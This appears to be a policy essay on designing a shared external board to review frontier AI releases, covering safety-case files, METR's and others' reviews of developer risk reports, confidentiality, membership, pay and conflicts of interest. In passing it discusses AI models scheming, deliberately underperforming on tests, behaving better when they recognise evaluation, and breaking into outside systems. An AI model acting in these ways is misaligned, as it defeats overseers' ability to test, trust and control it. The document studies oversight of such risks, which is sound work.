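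| Publication of weights | Whether the model is safe enough without the developer's safeguards | The same, plus tests of modified versions | At least as long as a launch | Nothing, once people have copies |

The times are rough suggestions, since nobody has measured how long such a board needs. Anderljung and colleagues wanted at least six months of outside scrutiny for the frontier models of 2023, the time they say evaluators had with GPT-4 before its launch. The American government's window is 30 days.

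### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. It relied mainly on the model's results on tests of those abilities. The case covered use inside the company rather than a release, but a review board would have had to ask the same questions about it as about a release.

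*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review by a six-person team with experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation. For some members, it was their first safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of one person's work.

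They worked from public documents: the safety case, DeepMind's safety framework and the model card (a short summary of the model and its tests). DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write their own safety case tend to look for reasons they are right. After studying the method, each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed them. Two members then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. The team also assessed the test results, read the literature DeepMind had cited and made its own list of ways the deployment could lead to severe harm. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that parts of the safety case fail.

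Many of the problems were visible on the first reading, once the members pooled their notes. Barrett and colleagues say they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing if they had had closer contact. Instead they spent much of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a deployment or had published it as research. The document did not define "severe harm", so they adopted their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees. The argument relied on human oversight but did not explain how that oversight worked. The reviewers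 found no log of hazards, no target for acceptable risk and no estimate of the risk that remained.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. It set no measurable limit. Meanwhile, developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case relied on the model lacking, because those abilities also make products more useful.

The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly at those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that it would lack the abilities in real use. They also found a counterexample to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which was a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

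The reviewers established that outsiders could not check the conclusion from the published text, but they did not show that the model was dangerous. They held the document to the standard of a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have meant it to meet, and some of the missing papers may exist inside the company. They also called the case unusually explicit for the field. A board that receives only public papers will be equally unable to check a developer's conclusions.

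### The contents of a usable file

What Barrett and colleagues asked developers to supply amounts to most of the file a board would need:

1. The exact version of the model, with the tools, memory, monitors and safeguards around it. Test results for one version guarantee little about the next.
2. The decision the developer wants, including who would get what kind of access and when.
3. The deployment setting: the users, their tasks, how much the model may do without a person's approval, and who can stop it.
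4. The claims, with words such as "severe harm" defined, and a statement of what evidence would overturn them.
5. The evidence for each claim. For a test, this means its design, the prompts and tools, the pass mark and the reason for choosing it, and any check on whether the model was deliberately underperforming.
6. The known gaps, including the parts the developer considers weakest and its reasons for accepting the risk that remains.
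7. The conditions that would reopen the case, such as a new version, a jump in ability, wider access or a near miss.

They also want reviewers to be able to run tests themselves and read transcripts of the model at work. If a developer won't allow that, it should at least hand over representative logs, examples of failures and proof that the controls it describes were running. They want the organisation, not named employees, to sign the case, so that staff do not take criticism personally.

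A research team's request needs only the first three items and its own plan. For published weights, the seventh item is much less useful, so the board has to rely more on the fifth and sixth.

The chair can check that all seven items are present before assigning reviewers. This check would take an afternoon and would have caught much of what was wrong with the DeepMind document. Sending the file in two parts would also help. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, so the chair could hold back the developer's risk analysis until each reviewer has written their own.

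### What METR could see inside Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has seen much more material at Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that the company's deployed models carried a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began its official review of the report in August 2025. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team and sample data from the company's tests.

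METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Over the whole review, METR's list shrank from six significant issues to three and from 17 minor ones to nine. METR agreed that the risk was low. To check Anthropic's answers, METR had asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent.

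The next review, of Claude Opus 4.6, took three weeks. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February 2026, including five passages it planned to redact, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised two main objections. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities beyond a survey of 16 employees. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic's revisions. It again agreed with the conclusion, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a board reviewing a model before release does not have.

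METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey more closely. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability participants could choose was "below 50 per cent", so even if they had all chosen it, the chance could have been anywhere from zero to a half. Five people first gave other answers. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anyone who read only Anthropic's summary would have assumed that this person had answered no.

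METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the model's months in public use.

METR's access has varied since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal text and described the review as relatively lightweight. METR's second review of the same August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data. Its reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

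The difference between the public and private versions of that report shows why access mattered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was also plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reviewer who saw only that version would not have known how close the figure was to two.

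Handing over raw records can also help the developer find incidents it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

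### Who sets the question

In all of these reviews, the developer wrote the argument and the reviewers responded to it. Anderljung and colleagues give reasons to worry about this in their ASPIRE framework, named for what they think outside scrutiny needs: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means that reviewers should try to discover problems nobody has listed, as scientists would, and not only run standard tests.

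To make reviews independent, they ask the developer to give up some control over who the reviewers are, how they are paid, what they examine, which methods they use, what access they get, and what happens to the results. A developer that controls the scope can exclude important questions, and one that controls access can in practice veto any review by withholding what the reviewers need.

Neither kind of control requires anyone to lie. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and said so in a footnote. Its agreement about automated research was honest, but a hurried reader could mistake it for approval of the whole report. Similarly, a board could truthfully report that a model had passed every test the board was allowed to see.

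The framework comes from a short workshop paper based on failures in other fields, such as those of Enron's auditors. Nobody has tested whether reviews that meet all six requirements catch more problems. But the point about scope follows from how any review works, and a board can act on it easily. The board should write the question itself and let the developer object in writing. If it can't get the material it needs to answer that question, it should recommend deferring the release and name what is missing, because an answer to an easier question would look like approval.

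### Confidential material

A developer will show outside reviewers more if it can withhold some of the material from the public, but it may also withhold the reasons for the reviewers' conclusion. In the reviews of early 2026, Anthropic could redact METR's text and veto publication, though it did not use the veto. For the later review of automated research, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether any finding depended on the redactions.

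METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing but must trust METR's judgement of it.

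Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that is not enough in general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other companies can copy what works, outside scientists can reach their own view and everyone can tell a good evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible.

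This problem is harder for a shared board, because some of its members may work for the competitors Anthropic had in mind. METR faced something similar in early 2026, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the four companies gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier reviews had allowed. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a separate private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. A board could likewise keep each developer's file separate and show members from rival companies only the public part.

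A secure reading room would help with the rest. Reviewers would read the file on the developer's equipment, take no copies away and have staff on hand to answer questions. AI developers have published little about such rooms. The closest arrangement is in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them company hardware and a place to work. Part-time academics could not embed themselves like that, but they could book a few days in a reading room. They would need to be able to request raw records, or they would see only what the developer had chosen to put in the file.

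Keeping the material in one place also protects it. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Confidential files would be much harder to protect if board members kept them at ten universities.

The board and the developer should agree on redaction rules before the review begins. The developer may remove facts from the board's text, but not conclusions. It marks each redaction and gives a reason, and the board states whether the missing material affected its recommendation. METR's 2025 review offers a workable test for judging redactions: how much the developer removed, whether its stated reasons hold up, whether they are fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether the removed text bears on any disagreement.

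### Early or late review

The board can't examine the exact version people will use until just before launch, when its advice is hard to act on. Test results from earlier in development go out of date because the model keeps changing.

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly came too late to inform decisions about release. Opus 4.6 was already public when METR's review appeared. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models of 15 July, but METR's review of its section on automated research did not appear until 5 November. A review that late is still useful for improving the next report.

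A board can review a model in two stages. Before training ends, it can agree with the developer on the claims, the tests and the results that would count as failure. When the final version is ready, reviewers check that the developer ran those tests on that version and look into anything unexpected. The file should include a digital fingerprint of the weights to identify the model the board reviewed. The developer also has to report any new tools or weaker safeguards, since the fingerprint won't show them.

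Even the second stage takes time. The DeepMind review needed about four person-months for one round of comments on a published paper. Six people working full time would have finished in about three weeks, which leaves little of a 30-day window for the developer to reply and almost none for a new test. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. A board might just as easily learn, two days before its deadline, that a model performed better than reported, and could then do little more than mention the error.

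Anderljung and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to a certification process that was rushed to keep up with a competitor's deliveries. A release board can guard against similar haste by pausing its review deadline whenever it requests a test that could change its recommendation. For a model offered through an API, the board could suggest giving a smaller group access in the meantime. Developers can't limit access this way if they publish the weights.

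## Choosing the members

A longer file only helps reviewers who understand it and have time to read it. Liang and colleagues wanted their board's members to be knowledgeable, representative and legitimate. To be representative, the board would need people from academia, industry and civil society, and from a range of institutions and demographic groups. They did not specify who would appoint the members, how many there would be, how long they would serve or how much they would be paid.

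*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, discusses these questions for boards that serve a single company, so some of its answers need changing for a board that serves several.

### Who appoints the members

A company can let its directors pick the first members of its review board, as the Taser maker Axon did, or set up a formation committee to find them, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a committee, because choosing well takes time and expertise, and a bad first choice can make the board fail. They think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. At Meta's board, a committee of members selects new members after checking candidates' qualifications and backgrounds, and anyone may suggest a candidate.

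A shared board has no single set of directors to make the first appointments. If the participating developers make them together, the board starts with the dominance that Liang and colleagues warned against. The European Union used an open call for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission publishes selection criteria and appoints members from the applicants. It puts qualified applicants who are not appointed on a reserve list, which it can use to replace members who leave early. A private founder can also use an open call and a reserve list, though it lacks the Commission's public authority.

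Board members who choose their own successors tend to recruit people who think as they do. To counter this, an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, could fill a third of the seats.

### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Five of the eight members were academics, according to Google's (2019) biographies of them: Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy; Bubacarr Bah, an applied mathematician; De Kai, an early researcher in machine translation; Joanna Bryson, who works on psychology and AI; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher. The others were William Burns,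 a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone and automation company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Many Google employees objected to James. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reports that her think tank took a hard line on immigration and had argued against protecting LGBTQ rights, and that critics pointed out some AI systems already misidentified transgender people. Gibbens was contentious because her company worked for the defence industry, and thousands of employees had protested against Google's work on drone imaging for the US Air Force. Acquisti said on 30 March that he would not take up his seat. By 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed a letter against James's appointment. O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives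 to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that the number of employees later passed 2,400. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

Bryson, a member of Google's ATEAC, writes in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that Google told her it had looked for people who knew things the company did not, who differed widely from one another, and who would speak bluntly but also listen. She recalls that an email "finally revealed" the other members, so she had apparently agreed to serve without knowing who they were. She thought the council would have tested Google's draft policy on face recognition well, and that people were less safe without the council.

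Several of the experts consulted for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* blamed the way Google chose the members. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University noted that the company announced the council without explaining its selection criteria. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, objected that the council had only one philosopher, and compared this to a law council with one lawyer. Bryson answers that the council was never an ethics board and needed as many kinds of knowledge as possible.

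A formation committee would probably have caught the procedural mistakes. It could have published the criteria, told candidates who else was under consideration, and shown a shortlist to employees and outside groups before the announcement. Google would then have heard the objections to James while it could still change the list or defend it.

But the committee could not have settled the disagreement behind those objections. Google wanted a wide range of opinion, and many of its employees thought somebody with James's views should have no say over technology that affects immigrants and transgender people. Any committee would have had to side with one of them. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have chosen James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right. If so, the company had made a political choice, and a committee it appointed might well have made the same one. A committee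 also could not have stopped Google from closing the council once the protests began. That would have taken a charter or contract guaranteeing the council a minimum term.

The founder of a shared board should show every candidate the draft list of members and allow time for public comment before confirming anyone. The developers should also commit to keeping the board running for a fixed period, say two years, even if people complain about its members.

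### How many members, and what they should know

Google's council had eight members. Schuett and colleagues count 11 on Axon's first board, 20 on Microsoft's internal ethics committee and 22 on Meta's Oversight Board. A bigger board can take more cases and include more points of view, but qualified people are scarce and large groups find it harder to agree. One member with a conflict of interest has more influence on a small board.

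Two designs from 2026 are smaller, with five to seven members each. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a body with one seat each for AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. One seat for AI research is enough for this body because it would judge companies' public statements about who can stop a system and would never examine a model. A release board needs more technical members.

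*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a panel to check the confidential evidence behind safety claims in conference papers. Only tenured or tenure-track academics, staff of government AI safety institutes, and researchers from established evaluation organisations could serve on it. Such a panel could examine a developer's evidence closely, but it has no obvious place for a patients' advocate or a trade unionist.

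Choosing members for their knowledge can therefore conflict with choosing them for representation. Lin wanted trained ethicists on Google's council, while Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League told the same magazine that people are experts on their own experience and that companies should seek out the people AI is most likely to harm. The European regulation faces a similar conflict between expertise and national representation, and it puts expertise first. It calls for at least one expert from each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area, which could take up half of the panel's 60 seats, but it allows exceptions if suitable people have not applied or the panel would lack important expertise.

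Only about three members read each file, so every group of reviewers needs to be varied, as well as the board as a whole. Each group should include someone who can assess the tests, someone who knows the main area of risk, and someone who can speak for the people the release would affect. The third reviewer doesn't need to understand the statistics without help, as long as the other two can explain them.

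Schuett and colleagues also say that senior people find it easier to get information and to influence a company's decisions, which matters most when a board can only advise. But senior people are harder to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. A board could have well-known chairs and mid-career reviewers. Famous members mainly help a company's public relations.

### Seats for developers

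The three requirements conflict most over seats for developers. Liang and colleagues thought the public would be right to distrust a board that developers dominated. They also feared that a board without developers would be "untethered to reality" and achieve less. They called for a pragmatic balance but did not specify one.

Later designs are stricter. Rosenbacke and colleagues give no seat to any laboratory being judged. The European panel excludes anyone whose job or contract with an AI provider could affect their independence. Industry instead sits on a separate Advisory Forum with academics and civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The NeurIPS proposal lets industry researchers advise as non-voting consultants when no voting member has the necessary expertise, and requires the panel to record what they contribute.

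A board that excluded everyone with ties to a developer would lose a lot of knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) points out that many experts on the most advanced models own shares in the companies that build them, and a ban on all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. The paper proposes barring these experts from leading an audit of a company whose shares they hold, but letting them help with one if they disclose their holdings. It also suggests letting recent employees take on narrow technical tasks where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them.

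A developer's staff can share what they know with the board without having a vote on it. An engineer can explain a puzzling test result or correct a mistake in a draft, and the board can publish the developer's written objections. The developer loses little influence by not having a vote, since it makes the final decision anyway.

The developer whose release is under review should answer questions but not act as a reviewer. In the 2022 design, by contrast, the developer was always one of at least three reviewers. That made some sense when the board was judging an outside researcher's request, but at a product launch the developer would be judging its own application. Whether employees of rival developers should review the release is a question of conflicts of interest.

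### Terms and removal

Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can renew twice, for up to nine years. Both small 2026 designs have fixed three-year terms, and the European panel has renewable two-year terms. Longer terms give members time to learn the work, but technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a member who hopes for renewal has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single three-year term removes that incentive, and if a third of the members leave each year, the board never loses all its experience at once.

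Schuett and colleagues would allow a board to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking its code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. In the design by Rosenbacke and colleagues, only a majority of the other members can remove someone. This prevents developers and funders from removing members, but on a board of six, three members could expel a fourth, and the proposal does not require a particular reason. It would be safer to require two-thirds of the other members and to list the grounds in advance: leaking confidential material, hiding an interest, or repeatedly failing to deliver reviews. The last ground is important because one late reviewer can make the whole board miss a deadline.

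Members may also resign in protest, as Acquisti did and most of Axon's board did three years later.

### Hours and pay

Schuett and colleagues describe three levels of time commitment: full time, about 15 to 20 hours a week, and an hour or two a week. They found no outside board that required full-time work. Axon's board officially met twice a year, and Bryson understood that Google wanted about four days a year from each member.

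Suppose a board handles 24 releases a year and assigns three reviewers to each, and each reviewer spends 40 hours on a release. The board needs 24 × 3 × 40 = 2,880 hours of reviewing a year. The table shows what this means for members who work 48 weeks a year.

| | 2 hours a week | 15 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each member gives in a year | 96 | 720 |
| Members needed for 2,880 hours | 30 | 4 |
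| Time to finish one 40-hour review | 20 weeks | Nearly 3 weeks |
| Hours each member can give in two weeks | 4 | 30 |

Neither 30 members giving two hours a week nor four giving 15 could finish their reviews within a two-week deadline, although either board would have enough hours over a year. By the deadline, a member giving two hours a week has done a tenth of a review, and one giving 15 is still ten hours short. Recruiting more people at two hours a week helps only if the chair splits each review among ten of them, but then all 30 members would work on every case and nobody would read a whole file.

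The same 30 members could meet the deadline if they worked their 96 hours in blocks. The board has 72 reviews to do in a year, or two or three per member, and each takes two weeks at 20 hours a week. Members would need to know in advance when they might be called on. If six were on call at any time, enough for two cases at once, each member would be on call for about ten weeks a year. If cases arrived at random, averaging one a fortnight, three or more would still arrive in the same fortnight about twice a year. This would probably happen more often in practice, because developers time launches to compete with one another.

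The number of members needed also depends heavily on how long a review takes. The NeurIPS proposal allows 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel, at most half of the 120 hours assumed here. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case spent roughly 600 hours on it in total. Reviewing 24 releases that thoroughly would take about 150 members working two hours a week, so a board can do so for only a few releases.

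The board can also save time on easier cases. Under the NeurIPS proposal, one reviewer with the right expertise can handle a case that does not involve dangerous biology or chemistry, cyberattacks, deception or crossing a systemic-risk threshold. If half of the 24 releases qualified, the total would fall to 1,920 hours, and 20 members would be enough.

People who clear two weeks for a review will expect payment. Liang and colleagues wrote that board members, too, would need strong incentives to take part, but did not specify them. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for every meeting they attended, and travel costs. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. With two meetings a year, 30 members on Axon's terms would cost $450,000 a year, while four on the lowest six-figure salary would cost $400,000, so cost is not much of a reason to prefer one board over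 the other.

Unpaid seats would go mostly to people whose employers let them do the work in paid time, such as professors, which would make the board less representative. Buolamwini wanted companies to pay for community reviews of their products. The European panel pays members per task, and only for tasks the EU's AI Office requests, so a member who prepares a warning on their own initiative gets expenses at most. A shared board should pay a set fee per review, whatever the reviewer concludes, from money that no single developer controls.

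### A fixed board or a pool

On a fixed board, the same few people review every case, so they remember their earlier decisions and developers learn what to expect. This continuity could help norms emerge from a series of decisions, which was the hope behind the 2022 proposal. But a board of seven cannot cover every subject or handle three launches in two weeks.

A board with a standing pool appoints many members and assigns a few to each case. The European panel works this way. Its first 60 experts took office in June 2026. For each task, the Commission may name a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. It consults the panel's chair first and considers the experts' expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. The most serious step, a formal alert to the AI Office about a risky model, still needs a majority of the whole panel. Brundage and colleagues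 also prefer a broad pool of auditors to a small group, because a broad pool brings in more expertise and a wider range of methods, and does not depend on any one organisation.

A pool is less consistent, since two groups of three may judge similar releases differently. It also gives a lot of power to whoever picks the reviewers, because a chair who knows the members well can often predict who will be lenient. The NeurIPS proposal to spread reviews across several institutions addresses both problems. The conference's senior organisers would assign each case, so authors could not look for the most lenient host, and a central panel would check a sample of the results for consistency.

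Nobody has yet compared the two arrangements for AI releases, but a busy shared board could combine them. A core of five to seven members would set the standards, compare each draft recommendation with earlier ones and provide the chairs. A pool of about 30 would write the reviews. To keep a chair from steering the result, the board could choose reviewers at random from members who are on call, have the right expertise and have no conflict of interest.

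A new board could start with five or six members and recruit the pool once developers send more cases. Four cases in the first year would take 480 hours, which those members could manage in blocks of time.

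## Conflicts of interest and rivals who review one another

A board can draw reviewers at random from members without a conflict of interest only if it has enough such members. Since most experts on the newest models have some tie to a developer, the board has to decide which ties matter and what to do about each.

### Six kinds of stake

A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias a reviewer's judgement, whether or not it does. The clearest case is a reviewer who works for the developer whose release is under review, because the reviewer's pay and standing with colleagues may depend on approval.

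A board member who works for a rival company gains when the board delays another company's product. Board members can also be biased toward leniency, since a company that expects to submit its own release next month has a reason to be lenient now and hope for the same in return. Nobody could tell from the vote which motive had influenced it. Rivals also learn about the product from its file, whatever the board recommends.

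An academic may depend on the developer for grants, consulting fees or free computing time. A pending grant application is a bigger problem than a grant spent years ago, because the developer can still refuse the application.

Conflict rules written for medicine would probably miss a researcher who wants access to a model, because no money changes hands. But if a developer proposes to publish a model's weights, approval gives access to every researcher who wants it, and a rule excluding all of them would exclude most academics in the field. The board should therefore treat access as a conflict only when a researcher has made a specific request to the applicant or has an existing arrangement that the applicant could end.

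A board member who owns shares in the applicant gains from approval, and one who owns shares in a rival may gain from delay. A member who holds both through a broad index fund has little at stake in either outcome.

Campaigners with a declared position are the hardest to classify. Anyone who knows enough to review a model probably has opinions about AI, and campaigners often speak for the people a release could harm, so a general view should not disqualify them. A campaigner who has publicly demanded that the board block the release under review should be disqualified, because they would lose face by changing their mind after reading the file. So should an academic who has publicly praised that release.

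A campaigner can also have a financial tie through their organisation. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA, the American drug regulator, has given less attention to such ties than to those of its scientific advisers. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, many members of the public who spoke for approval at an FDA hearing on a Sprout Pharmaceuticals drug had taken money from the company, for instance for travel, or represented groups in an allied coalition. A release board should therefore ask who funds a member's organisation as well as who pays the member.

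### Financial ties and votes at the FDA

The FDA's advisory committees provide the best evidence on whether such stakes change votes. These are panels of outside experts, mostly scientists, with one representative for patients and one for consumers. They vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency then makes its own decision.

Conflicts of interest on these committees used to be common. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, cites a newspaper investigation which found that at least one voting member had a conflict at 92 per cent of meetings between January 1998 and June 2000. At the 102 meetings about a specific product, a third of the experts had one.

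*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes of 1,379 committee members with the financial interests they had reported. The data covered almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to the journal that published the study (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016). Members whose only tie was to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Members who served on advisory boards for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

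If a member without ties would favour the company half the time, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises that chance to 60 per cent, and multiplying them by five raises it to 83 per cent. The table shows how one member with raised odds affects a group in which everyone else is equally likely to vote either way.

| One member's chance of favouring the company | Chance of a favourable majority, 11 members | Chance of a favourable majority, 3 members |
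|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (no tie) | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 52 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 83 per cent | 58 per cent | 67 per cent |

This may be why other researchers found that conflicts hardly affected outcomes. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reports that Peter Lurie led a Public Citizen study of 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. His team found only a weak relationship between some types of conflict and votes, and calculated that excluding the members concerned would not have changed any result. Public Citizen still recommended that members with large conflicts step aside. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper that also found little practical effect on outcomes. One biased vote is much more likely to change the result on a release board that gives each file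 to three reviewers than on a large committee.

The studies cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, because these ties were not assigned at random and a company may hire experts who already think well of its drug. This hardly matters for a board choosing reviewers, since somebody who works only for the applicant is likely to lean towards it either way.

It matters more for explaining why members with several ties showed no clear bias. An expert paid by several companies may have no single company to please, or experts in such demand may also have reputations to protect. Only the first explanation would be a reason to pay board members from a common fund.

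Members of research ethics boards also have industry ties. In a survey of members at American academic institutions, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2006, Eric Campbell and colleagues found that 36 per cent had had a financial relationship with industry in the previous year. About 15 per cent said that during that year their board had considered a study sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by one of its competitors, and little more than half of those members said they always disclosed the tie. The survey did not measure whether the ties changed decisions, but it suggests that boards should not rely on members to disclose ties unprompted.

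### What each remedy can do

Disclosure takes little effort and lets the board keep all its members. Readers who know that a reviewer has a grant from the applicant can discount the review, but the reviewer's vote still counts in full. The chair should ask each member about ties in every case and publish the answers with the recommendation. Asking once is not enough, because a grant from Google raises a different concern when the applicant is Meta than when it is Google.

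A conflicted member who can advise but not vote still has much of their influence, because they can persuade the members who do vote during the discussion. The board can limit this influence by taking the advice in writing, publishing it under the member's name and deliberating without them.

A recused member does not see the file, join the discussion or vote. Recusal deals with bias in that case more thoroughly than any other measure, but it can also remove the one person who understands the problem. Public Citizen gives the example of an FDA meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart and circulation. The committee's only cardiologist had a conflict, and partly for that reason no cardiologist took part. A release board could lose its only virologist in the same way, so it should have at least two experts in each main area of risk.

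A cooling-off period covers stakes that have just ended or are about to begin. Someone who recently left the applicant may still have friends and shares there, and a reviewer's hope of working there soon would not appear on a disclosure form. A board could bar former employees from reviewing the applicant's releases for two years after they leave, and ask reviewers not to accept work or money from an applicant for a year after reviewing its release. The lengths are a matter of judgement, since longer periods exclude more people with recent technical knowledge.

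Assigning reviewers at random prevents a chair from picking a friendly reviewer and a developer from lobbying the likely reviewer in advance. It does not remove conflicts of interest, so the chair has to screen members before the draw.

None of these measures helps if the applicant can threaten the board's budget. *How to design an AI ethics board* warns that a company paying a board directly could use the money as leverage, and points to Meta's Oversight Board as an alternative. Meta funds that board through a trust, which it pays several years in advance. The board's budget was about $20 million a year. But Meta appoints the trustees, so it still has some influence over the money.

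A shared board can improve on this by having several developers pay into one fund. Each would pay three years in advance under a published formula and get no refund if it left. Trustees whom the developers did not appoint would spend the money. The sums need not be large. Paying 30 members on the terms Axon offered its board would cost about $450,000 a year, so six developers paying equal shares would each owe $225,000 for three years. Staff, secure rooms and outside tests would add to that.

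A board with pooled funding still depends on the industry as a whole, because all the contributors might prefer quick approvals and all of them decide whether to renew their funding. A foundation's contribution would help, provided the money didn't come from one developer's founders or investors. The trustees should also cap any contributor's share, at a quarter for example, and keep a year's costs in reserve so that losing one contributor could not close the board in the middle of a dispute.

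### A board of 15 with ten conflicts

Suppose a board of 15 votes on recommendations as a whole and needs a quorum of eight voters. A developer submits a launch for review. One member works for that developer, four work for its rivals, three have funding from it and two want access to its models. If nobody belongs to two groups, ten members have a conflict. Barring them all leaves too few voters for a decision, but if they all vote, they outnumber the other members two to one.

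The five company employees have the most direct stakes, so none of them should vote. That leaves five members with no ties and five with weaker ones. The five without ties need at least three of the others to reach the quorum of eight. To be credible, the board should have more voters without ties than with them, so at most four members with weaker ties should vote.

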